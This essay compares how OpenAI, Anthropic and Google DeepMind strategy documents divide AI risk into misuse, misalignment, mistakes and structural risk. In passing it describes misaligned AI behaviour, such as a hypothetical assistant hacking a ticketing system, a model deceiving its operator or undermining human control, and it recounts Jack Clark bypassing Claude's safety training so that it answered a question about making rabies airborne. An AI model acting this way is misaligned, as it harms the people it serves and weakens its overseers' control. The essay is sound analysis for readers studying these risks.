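# How frontier AI developers' safety strategy documents scope misalignment, misuse and structural risk

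## Where the division into misuse, accidents and structural risk comes from

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Three of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini), have published strategy documents in which they explain which AI risks they see and how they plan to handle them. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are operating rules that tie required safeguards to a model's capabilities or the risk it poses. Strategy documents are looser, and developers use them to argue, rank problems and decide which problems are someone else's responsibility. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

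The safety strategy documents mostly sort risks by how the harm comes about, rather than by subject (pandemics, hacking, unemployment). They use four terms for nearly all of this sorting.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A fraudster who clones a stranger's voice for a scam call is misusing the software, which works as he intends.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against what its developers or users intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold.

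A mistake is harm that an AI system causes unknowingly and that nobody intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that failed to recognise sarcasm and advised putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick.

Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing the behaviour of any one person or system would not have prevented. For example, if machines came to write most of what people read and readers no longer knew what to trust, no single chatbot or article would have caused the problem.

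The border between misalignment and mistakes is the least firm of these, because it depends on what a machine can "know", a question the DeepMind paper answers in technical terms. Older writing calls both "accidents". Usage still varies. Four of the paper's co-authors announced it in a blog post that used "accidents" for the area the paper calls "mistakes". The words also carry different suggestions about blame. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, once commented on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounds more as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, which matters when the person choosing the label works for a developer.

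### The argument of 2019

Structural risk entered the discussion of AI through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Both writers were political scientists. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They thanked OpenAI, among others, for institutional support, so the idea had ties to an AI developer from the start. Dafoe later co-wrote DeepMind's paper.

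Analysts at the time usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, and standard examples included deepfakes for political disruption and drones used as flying bombs. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. People who worried about misuse discussed whether researchers should submit dangerous findings to review before publishing them, while those who worried about accidents tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail when conditions change.

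Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division into misuse and accidents was short-sighted, though not wrong, because it covers only the last step of the causal chain, where a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, with earlier places to intervene.

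They make this point most sharply with a counterfactual. Someone thinking about misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious person had had different motives or no access to the AI system. Someone thinking about accidents asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more careful or more competent. Both questions assume that changing one agent would have made a real difference to the risk. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

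The article's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, railway timetables were so interdependent that governments had to mobilise quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions made under uncertainty into a general war. Nobody had misused the trains, and they had not malfunctioned. The article acknowledges that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of a structural cause than as evidence that there was one.

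The first part of the argument is that AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, and better data collection and processing might let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles. A state that fears losing its forces has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive. AI would then have raised the risk of war, even if the war itself involved no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see a similar pressure in cyber operations, where a technology that favours attackers would push states to break into each other's networks early. Outside security, they point to job losses, the erosion of privacy, and monopolies if AI gives increasing returns to big companies.

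In the second direction, structure affects AI, and they give a documented example. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed brittle computer vision. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More engineers, or better ones, might have helped, but improving the vision system would not have removed the career and market pressures on them.

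This is the most persuasive example in the article, and also the one that fits least neatly. Had one team left one brake on, that person would probably have lived, so the particular death fails the test of a harm that no single change could have prevented. What the structure explains is why engineers under that kind of pressure keep making that kind of trade. The argument is about the level of risk, across many decisions, and it works as a second way of looking at an event that is also an accident. That is how its authors presented it: they wrote of a "perspective" to complement the other two. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, makes the overlap explicit and warns that a separate category of "structural risks" would have vague boundaries. DeepMind's authors, who cite the 2019 article, nonetheless list structural risks as an area alongside misuse, misalignment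 and mistakes, although they grant that the areas overlap. (Other critics go after the division itself; Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that misuse and misalignment will look nearly identical once people misuse AI by sending it off to act alone.)

Structural risks call for different remedies from misuse and accidents. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change everyone's incentives at once, provided the regulators have enough staff and competence. No authority can do this between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. Each side can build such weapons even while knowing that they are prone to accidents. Getting out of such a situation takes shared norms, which the article says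 require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as grounds for hope. They also wanted social scientists and historians to join a field that had mostly consulted engineers, ethicists and experts on dual-use technology.

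### Four documents of very different kinds

The oldest of the developers' documents is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of about 1,500 words that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published on 24 February 2023. Altman sets out the principles OpenAI cares about most and how it wants to introduce increasingly strong systems. He lists the risks in half a sentence at the start: misuse, "drastic accidents" and societal disruption.

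Twelve days later, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an unsigned essay of about 6,700 words, to explain its strategy and goals as more people were becoming aware of AI progress. Much of the essay describes the company's research and gives reasons for each line of work.

The second OpenAI text, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is a web page of about 3,000 words with no date or named author. Nolan (2025) described it as new on 7 March 2025 in the news article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, was then objecting to the page's account of how the company had released GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI calls the page a current snapshot of its principles.

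DeepMind's document is a research paper with 30 authors, published on 2 April 2025. It is 145 pages long, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Its purpose is narrower than that of the other three documents. Shah and colleagues present a technical approach to preventing severe harm, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They describe it as a roadmap with many open problems and hope it will help developers agree on standards.

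These differences matter most when something is missing. Altman could not have fitted every danger he took seriously into 1,500 words, so a gap in his post is weak evidence about what he or OpenAI believed. DeepMind's authors had room. Their examples of structural problems alone run from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to the possibility that AI systems are conscious. If a well-known danger is absent from a text of that size, lack of space is a poor explanation, and it becomes more reasonable to suspect that the authors overlooked it or chose to leave it out. (Only to suspect. They offer their list as examples and don't claim it is complete.)

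What a text covers depends on its subject as well as its length. DeepMind's paper is, by its title, about technical safety, so readers shouldn't expect it to discuss who profits from the company. Anthropic's essay has a broader scope, but Matuschak, in a public reading note headed *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that he finds no discussion of anyone's incentives: the founders', the funders', the employees' or the organisation's own. "Anyone's" is too strong, since Anthropic does write that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. But he is right that the essay doesn't discuss the money and careers inside Anthropic. Lack of space doesn't explain this omission, because Altman's text is less than a quarter as long and still describes the cap on OpenAI's shareholder returns, which he explains as a way of keeping the company's own incentives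 in check.

### Four ways to leave a problem aside

A developer that does not take on a problem can do one of four things with it in a strategy document.

1. Explicit exclusion: the authors state that the problem is out of scope. Shah and colleagues do this with mistakes, which they think much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.
2. Handing it to governance, meaning the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that bind or coordinate developers and users: the authors name the problem and assign it to governments, institutions or society at large. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that societies would have to find democratic ways of deciding about the trade-offs that come with AI's disruptive effects.
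3. Deferral: the authors accept the problem as relevant and leave it to later work. DeepMind's paper treats goal drift (a system's goals shifting over time) and the novel risks of superintelligence this way.
4. Not mentioning it: OpenAI's page of 2025 nowhere names human extinction.

A deferral is a kind of promise, and a reader can check a year later whether the work exists. Sometimes the promise is conditional. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it "may also pivot" towards helping policymakers with structural risks if making AI systems safe turned out to be easy, which commits it to very little in any other case. When a company hands a problem over to others, a reader can check whether anyone took it up. An exclusion promises nothing, but it is clear and usually comes with a reason that a reader can dispute.

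Silence about a risk is the hardest to interpret, and the best evidence is often an earlier text by the same author. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, points out that OpenAI had named extinction as a possibility in some of its past writing. OpenAI's new page mentions only "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", which could cover extinction but also much else. OpenAI made some kind of choice when it stopped using the plain word, though the page alone can't show why.

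The four ways can overlap, as they do for structural risk. Shah and colleagues exclude it from their scope, come close to handing it over by observing that addressing it often requires new norms or institutions and a broader political discussion, and defer the development of approaches to future work.

Part of the explanation lies in the concept. Under the 2019 definition, one actor's good behaviour barely changes a structural risk, and a developer's strategy document is mostly a plan for its own behaviour. The definition therefore gives every developer a defensible reason to set structural risk aside before considering whether it could help. That reason is only partly good, because developers take part in the races that worry people and can do something about them. In 2023, OpenAI pointed to a clause in its charter about assisting other organisations with safety, instead of racing them,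 in the late stages of AGI development. The clause might not hold under pressure, but it is an attempt by a single company to change the structure it competes in.

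## OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman names three risks at the start of *Planning for AGI and beyond* (misuse, "drastic accidents" and societal disruption), but he organizes OpenAI's plan around three short-term tasks: releasing stronger systems gradually, making models easier to steer, and starting a global conversation about governance, benefits and access. Readers therefore have to work out who should handle a given risk from who does the work in each task.

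Gradual release is largely a way to give people outside OpenAI time to adapt. OpenAI releases each system, watches how people use it and adjusts. Altman expects policymakers, institutions and the public to use the time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation. He lists bias, job displacement and the limits of what AI systems may do as questions that society will face, and he thinks it very hard to plan for them in a vacuum, since most expert predictions have been wrong. He therefore leaves unemployment to society, with OpenAI helping by allowing time between releases. He doesn't say how much time that should be.

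Altman attaches one condition to the policy. OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the upsides and downsides of releasing models shifted. His examples of downsides are empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. A misaligned model is oddly missing from the list, though these are only examples. By including the race, Altman concedes that OpenAI's own releases can make a structural risk worse.

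OpenAI planned to do most of the work on the second task itself. Altman cited the step from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of better steering. OpenAI planned to use AI to help people evaluate the output of more complex models, and later to help think up new alignment techniques. But Altman wanted others to help decide what the models should be steered towards. He wanted society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, with individual users free to choose within them. He hoped the world's institutions would eventually set those bounds, and added that they would need more capability and experience to do it.

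OpenAI doesn't assign the third task to anyone in particular. It "hopes for" a conversation about how to govern AI systems, distribute the benefits fairly and share access. These are the most clearly structural questions in the post, and the only concrete answer it offers is how OpenAI had set up its own company.

### What OpenAI asked of others

Altman also made a series of requests, scattered through the post. Some concern compute, the processing power that developers use to train models.

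| Request | Who would have to act | How firmly Altman put it |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide bounds on how people may use AI | The world's institutions | An eventual hope |
| Independent audits before releasing new systems | AGI developers, OpenAI included | Important; more detail promised for later in 2023 |
| Independent review before training future systems | AGI developers | May be important at some point |
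| A limit on how fast training compute grows | The most advanced developers | May be important at some point |
| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing it | Nobody named | Important |
| Insight into training runs above a certain scale | Major governments | Important |
| Coordinated slowing at critical junctures | AGI developers | Will likely be important |

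None of these items includes a number or a date, apart from the promise to say more about audits, but several would bind OpenAI as much as anyone else. Altman gives two reasons for slowing down together. He thinks a slower transition to very powerful AI is easier to make safe. He also thinks society may need time to adapt even if developers could solve the technical problems without the extra time, which is an argument from structural risk.

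In his long-term section, Altman warns that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people, could do grievous harm to the world, and so could "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead". In the second case the AI does what the regime wants, so better alignment techniques would not help and might even make the system more dependable for the regime. Slowing down, as the post requests, could also increase this second danger, because developers who slow down together lose ground to any regime that stays out of the agreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described the same problem between states in 2019. Altman doesn't say which of the two dangers he would accept more of to reduce the other.

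### The company structure as a safeguard

OpenAI's own contribution to addressing structural risk was its legal form. Altman cited the charter clause about assisting a rival project, the cap on shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit that governed the company. The nonprofit could override commercial interests, cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it, and pay for a very large experiment with universal basic income. He argued that without the cap, OpenAI might be tempted to capture value without limit and deploy something catastrophic along the way.

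In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up much of this. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, quotes the proposal, under which a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) would run the business and the nonprofit would pursue charity in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI then agreed to place the new corporation under the nonprofit. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and that day added a note to the 2023 post, warning that the post's information about the company's structure was out of date.

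OpenAI no longer caps its investors' profits. *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now hold the same ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's growth. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% at the closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest. The nonprofit previously had a right to all profits above the cap. It now has its shares and a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It is hard to work out whether the public lost money on the exchange because, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant.

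Removing the cap affects incentives as well as money. By Altman's own argument for the cap in 2023, its removal brings back the temptation it was meant to limit. The critics add that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, describes the same link between the company's value and the Foundation's wealth as a benefit because it pays for philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on "AI resilience". Both descriptions are accurate, but Taylor's does not address Altman's concern about incentives.

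The nonprofit kept control in a narrower form. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can a two-thirds majority of shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. At the closing, the only exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI promised a second exception within a year. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

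The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) forbids OpenAI's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. The company's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain considers the committee's approval right the most important improvement on the December 2024 proposal, but calls the overall outcome a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's former management-level control.

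The change in the treatment of AGI attracted less attention. OpenAI had once reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded them. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that the nonprofit no longer has any separate right over AGI and that Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. The California agreement does not include the power to cancel obligations to shareholders. The company must publish the charter, which still contains the charter clause, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, but the critics note that the clause is missing from the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

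The best-preserved parts protect decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release, and those decisions mostly concern misuse and misalignment. The losses were in the parts about who profits from AGI and who governs it.

### The page of 2025

Unlike Altman's statement two years earlier, *How we think about safety and alignment* defines its categories. It introduces them as three kinds of failure that OpenAI sees "from today's AI systems".

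OpenAI defines human misuse as "when humans apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values". Its examples are censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda, phishing, scams, and helping malicious actors do harm on a new scale.

An AI is misaligned when its behaviour is "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". It might take actions for its user that have unintended bad consequences, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control.

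Societal disruption is the effect of rapid change on the world or on individuals. OpenAI mentions social tension, inequality, and shifts in dominant values and norms. It also mentions the risk that authoritarian regimes pull ahead of democratic ones by making better use of AGI.

OpenAI's 2025 list of risks no longer includes "drastic accidents". Its definition of misalignment seems to cover them, because it doesn't require the AI system to know that it is causing harm. A chatbot that recommends glue on pizza isn't doing what its user intends, so it counts as misaligned under OpenAI's definition, whereas Shah and colleagues at DeepMind would call this a mistake.

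OpenAI's 2025 statement describes a smaller danger from autocratic regimes than its 2023 statement did, and classifies it differently. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that an autocratic regime with a lead in superintelligence could do as much harm as a misaligned machine. In 2025 its concern is that access to AGI will determine economic success and that the wrong governments will have more access. Part of the earlier concern now falls under misuse, in the form of surveillance and censorship. The 2025 statement comes closest to covering a catastrophe caused by a state in full control of its AI in a general phrase about harm on a new scale.

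OpenAI follows the definitions with five principles, and most of what it describes under them concerns misuse and misalignment:

- Embracing uncertainty means learning from evaluations and from releasing models step by step, and starting to mitigate risks such as malicious use, or a model that deceives its operator, before they fully develop.
- Defense in depth means stacking safeguards (safety training, monitoring after release, information security) so that an alignment failure or an attack would have to get past all of them.
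- Methods that scale are alignment techniques that improve as models become more capable.
- Human control is mainly about people's ability to instruct AI systems, supervise them and switch them off, though it also includes public input into how models should behave.
- Community effort covers publishing and funding research, supporting government testing institutes, proposing policy and making voluntary commitments.

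OpenAI says less about how to address societal disruption than about the other risks. As in 2023, it argues that step-by-step release gives society time to adapt. It has funded experiments in democratic input, and it proposes "common sense rules of the road" so that everyone can benefit from AI. None of the measures under its five principles is aimed at inequality or social tension. OpenAI wants rigorous measurement of its models' capabilities but does not suggest a way to measure their effects on society. It leaves the trade-offs to societies, which it says will have to decide on them democratically.

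One reason may be a rule that OpenAI states just before the principles, which is to mitigate each risk according to its impact and "how much we can affect it today". A developer can retrain a model this month but can do very little in that time about a country's distribution of income. The rule is sensible for dividing up an engineering budget, but it will give structural risk low priority however large it is, because impact counts for little when a developer can barely affect the risk today.

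OpenAI also makes fewer requests of other people on this page. It no longer mentions limits on compute, coordinated slowing, public standards for stopping a training run or government insight into large training runs. It lists voluntary commitments and refers readers to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, for the hard trade-offs. The page does not retract the earlier requests, and a page about a company's own principles is not the obvious place for them. OpenAI returned to public policy at more length in its 2026 proposals. The page is also no longer the company's latest general statement. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes a newer note in which Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out goals for a "third phase" of OpenAI.

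### When OpenAI would slow down

Critics of both texts repeatedly questioned Altman's condition about changing plans, because he never said what would trigger it. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines ExxonMobil issuing a beautiful statement on climate change. The company says it has listened to environmentalists and will do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat, but it keeps pumping oil in the meantime. Alexander finds OpenAI more believable than his imaginary ExxonMobil, but he has the same question about when it would act on its promises.

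He expects the reply that chatbots are harmless for now, so caution can wait. His answer is that even a harmless chatbot uses up time. Alignment researchers have until dangerous AI arrives to learn how to control it, and each advance brings that date closer. Over about a year, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. (Alexander thought this something of an overreaction.)

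Alexander argues that Altman's case for gradual release doesn't answer the objection because it doesn't justify going fast. Someone who wanted society to adapt to each system would release one, then wait for people to adapt and researchers to learn what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

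Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he reconstructs three better arguments on its behalf. First, a careful developer could build up a lead now and use it for safety work later, when the models are more worth studying. Second, using up the easy improvements in algorithms now would leave later progress dependent on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. Third, early scares might provoke a public response while there is still time for one. He doubts all three. Competitors had comparable language models within months, so the lead didn't last. Most of the alignment researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. All of this also depends on companies and governments behaving well later, when the stakes are higher.

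Alexander is right about the trigger, since Altman's text specifies it only as "at some point". He is less fair when he writes that OpenAI plans no change in the present. Altman claimed that the company was already becoming more cautious and would operate as if the risks were existential. But he named no release that OpenAI had delayed or dropped as a result, so readers can check little of his claim.

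Alexander called the charter clause a great start and asked for firmer terms. The California agreement preserved the charter in 2025 but did not specify who decides what counts as AGI, which rival projects are "value-aligned", and whether one of them has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's 2025 page also has a version of the condition, but a softer one. The company grants that a model's risks may one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. It would then work hard to mitigate them, test the model in secure settings, and perhaps restrict it to trusted users or release only things the model had helped to make, but it does not list stopping as an option. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers the page a strong document given its assumptions and agrees with releasing models step by step for now. He adds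 that this method works only if a developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

OpenAI attributed the disagreement over ChatGPT's release to different expectations about AGI. It wrote that those who expected a sudden jump to AGI saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn. That doesn't address Alexander's argument about lost time, which applies equally if progress is continuous. Mowshowitz similarly argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of money and attention into AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company, and that neither effect has much to do with whether progress is continuous.

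The MIRI author, who writes for himself and not for the institute, objects to the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and a trend can be very steep. OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s. He reads this as a prediction that centuries of change will happen in a few years, but OpenAI says only that the transformation will *start* within a few years. His main point still holds, that a developer can see a change coming and be unable to manage it by trial and error. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a practical version of this concern with Nolan. He said step-by-step release works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a great deal from the last.

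The MIRI author thinks that a company building something it believes might end humanity has the burden of showing that it won't. He thinks OpenAI instead treats uncertainty as permission to carry on, and he compares this with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement. The comparison is harsh, because those advertisers cast doubt on evidence that their products did harm, whereas OpenAI volunteers that its product might. His criticism is stronger when applied to OpenAI's central bet that it can use more intelligent AI to align superintelligence. OpenAI calls this "not yet proven" and says that new evidence could change its approach, but it doesn't say what evidence would, or what it would do if the bet failed.

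Miles Brundage reached a similar conclusion from the page's account of GPT-2. OpenAI attributes its caution over that model in 2019 to the belief in a sudden jump. Brundage replied that the decision did not depend on that belief, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing lessons at each one. He feared that the retelling set up a rule under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company holds anything back. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, but it may have edited the passage without changing the argument. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as describing "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and the page now has "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

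### What the critics found missing

The MIRI author's other complaint is that OpenAI leaves out difficulties it has acknowledged before. In 2025 it recommended remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes for autonomous systems. Ten years earlier, Altman had discussed similar measures on his blog and doubted that they would prevent anything except accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. OpenAI does not explain on the page whether he has changed his mind, or why.

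A second example is less convincing. OpenAI cites its research on AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in a model's work, as a method that scales. The critic objects that a year after publishing that research, OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. But OpenAI's stated reason was that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and AI-written critiques are an attempt to extend that supervision. They may well fail, but citing them doesn't contradict the earlier warning, although the page would be more candid if it repeated that warning.

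Mowshowitz grants that OpenAI's three categories are complete in a technical sense, because either a person does something bad on purpose, an AI system does something bad that nobody intended, or things turn out badly without either. But he objects that OpenAI describes each category too narrowly.

He thinks OpenAI's definition of misuse leans too heavily on law and on "democratic values", a phrase he calls a semantic stop sign. If someone uses AI to assemble a new virus, the worry is hardly whether it was legal or democratic. OpenAI clearly means to include that case, since it mentions malicious actors, so the flaw is in how it words the definition. A harder case is a government that watches its citizens under a law it wrote to allow this. OpenAI lists surveillance as an example of misuse, but the definition, taken literally, requires a violation of both laws and democratic values, and this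 government has broken no law.

His more important criticism concerns how disaster could happen without misuse or misalignment. Companies, governments and individuals hand decisions to AI systems because the systems do the job better and competitors are doing the same. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, but people gradually lose control of the outcome. He would make this a fourth category, or at least give it prominence within the third. It is a structural risk in almost exactly the 2019 sense, because a company that alone kept humans in charge would fall behind.

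OpenAI writes about networks of AI agents that might replicate, collaborate or adapt their own objectives, which goes well beyond the "mere tool" that Mowshowitz accuses it of imagining. It also counts the undermining of human control as a form of misalignment. But its remedy is engineering that lets people intervene and deactivate a system, which helps only if they want to intervene. Mowshowitz asks what happens when people have a strong incentive not to, because the system earns more without them. None of the five principles addresses that case.

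OpenAI's examples of societal disruption also support him. Inequality, social tension, new norms and authoritarian governments pulling ahead all involve some people gaining on others in a world that people still run. Yet OpenAI writes that each of its three kinds of failure carries risks as severe as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", so by its own account societal disruption could end as badly as misaligned AI. OpenAI gives no example of how that might happen, and it leaves the decisions to societies.

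## Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety"

"Core Views on AI Safety", published in 2023, treated societal disruption as one of only two sources of risk from AI. OpenAI's 2025 list of failures put disruption last and attached few measures to it. Both risks in Anthropic's essay depend on a forecast that AI will improve very quickly. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and Anthropic guessed that it would grow another thousandfold over the next five years. It thought such trends supported a more than 10% chance that broadly human-level AI would arrive within a decade. It also acknowledged that the whole picture might be wrong, and that working on AI might have biased its staff towards believing it.

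The first source is what Anthropic calls the technical alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that people can steer once they are about as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. Someone supervising a system more competent than any human expert is in the novice's position, and would have trouble noticing that it was pursuing goals that conflict with people's interests.

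The second source is the disruption that rapid progress would cause to employment, the macroeconomy, and power structures within and between nations. Most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural in 2019 fits here. Anthropic thinks this disruption could be catastrophic in itself and would also make it harder to build AI carefully. It warns that competitive races could make careful development harder too.

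This is the main reason Anthropic gives for saying that the two risks compound each other. The essay explains only how disruption could lead to badly built AI, but other passages suggest another link. One of Anthropic's main alignment techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic notes that RLHF also generates economic value, and it expects that if safety proves easy, its alignment work will speed up the useful applications of AI. Companies can hand more jobs to a system that reliably does what they want, so success at alignment could bring disruption sooner.

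### Where misuse and mistakes fit

Anthropic does not count misuse as a third source of risk. It mentions misuse mainly when describing the dangers that would remain if alignment proved easy, and groups it with toxic output as an extension of today's problems. Matuschak objected that the two-part model ignores "bad people doing bad things", which worried him much more at the time than technical alignment failures did.

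He is mostly right about the model. An obedient AI system that helps a terrorist design a weapon has no hostile goals of its own, and the harm doesn't come from an economy changing too fast. Anthropic could reply that it wants its systems to be "harmless" as well as helpful and honest, and that a robustly harmless system would refuse. Misuse of Anthropic's own models would then be a training problem, which belongs under the first source. But this reply doesn't cover a terrorist who uses a model from a less careful company.

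Anthropic's staff had thought about misuse. Jack Clark, a co-founder who led the policy team at the time, recalled demonstrating Claude in a talk to the Congressional AI Caucus. He said he bypassed its safety training to show lawmakers how loose the safeguards on such models were, and it played along with a question about making rabies airborne.

"Core Views on AI Safety" treats misuse as a main danger only in the scenario where alignment is easy, presumably because runaway AI would overshadow it in the others. But misuse is no less likely when alignment is hard, because criminals and hostile governments can more easily exploit a model that developers can't reliably train to refuse.

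Anthropic gives mistakes more weight than DeepMind, which excludes them. It describes how untrustworthy systems could cause a catastrophe if they "strategically pursue dangerous goals" or make "more innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations". In this account, a race first pressures a company or government into deploying a system too early, and the system then fails in one of these two ways. An innocent mistake can therefore be the final step in a failure that began with a structural problem, much as it was in the case of Uber's disabled brake.

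Anthropic doesn't explain further how such mistakes might happen, and it describes no research programme devoted to them. The essay doesn't explicitly exclude them, or anything else, from its scope. Readers have to infer the limits of that scope from the company's plans, most of which depend on how hard alignment turns out to be.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic thinks developing safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divides this range into three scenarios. In the first, RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback in RLHF with AI feedback guided by written principles.

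| Scenario | How hard safety is | Main danger | Anthropic's stated role | Place of structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques largely suffice | Toxicity, deliberate misuse, widespread automation, shifts in international power | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce near-term harms; possibly help policymakers | One of the biggest remaining risks |
| Intermediate | It takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, which can succeed | Catastrophe from a safety failure | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems | Not mentioned |
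| Pessimistic | Essentially unsolvable | AI more capable than people, which nobody can control | Gather evidence that safety techniques don't work, and sound the alarm | Not mentioned as a risk, though the remedy is collective action by the world's institutions |

The optimistic scenario is the only one in which Anthropic says it might pivot to helping policymakers with structural risks. In the intermediate scenario, where it expects its research to matter most, its role is entirely technical.

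The pessimistic scenario depends on governance more than the other two do. The world would have to stop developing dangerous AI, and in a "near-pessimistic" variant it would halt progress while researchers caught up. The evidence Anthropic promises to provide would help states agree that there is a problem. But Anthropic doesn't discuss who would set up the monitoring and penalties that Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought necessary. Institutions that start on them only after a warning may well be too late.

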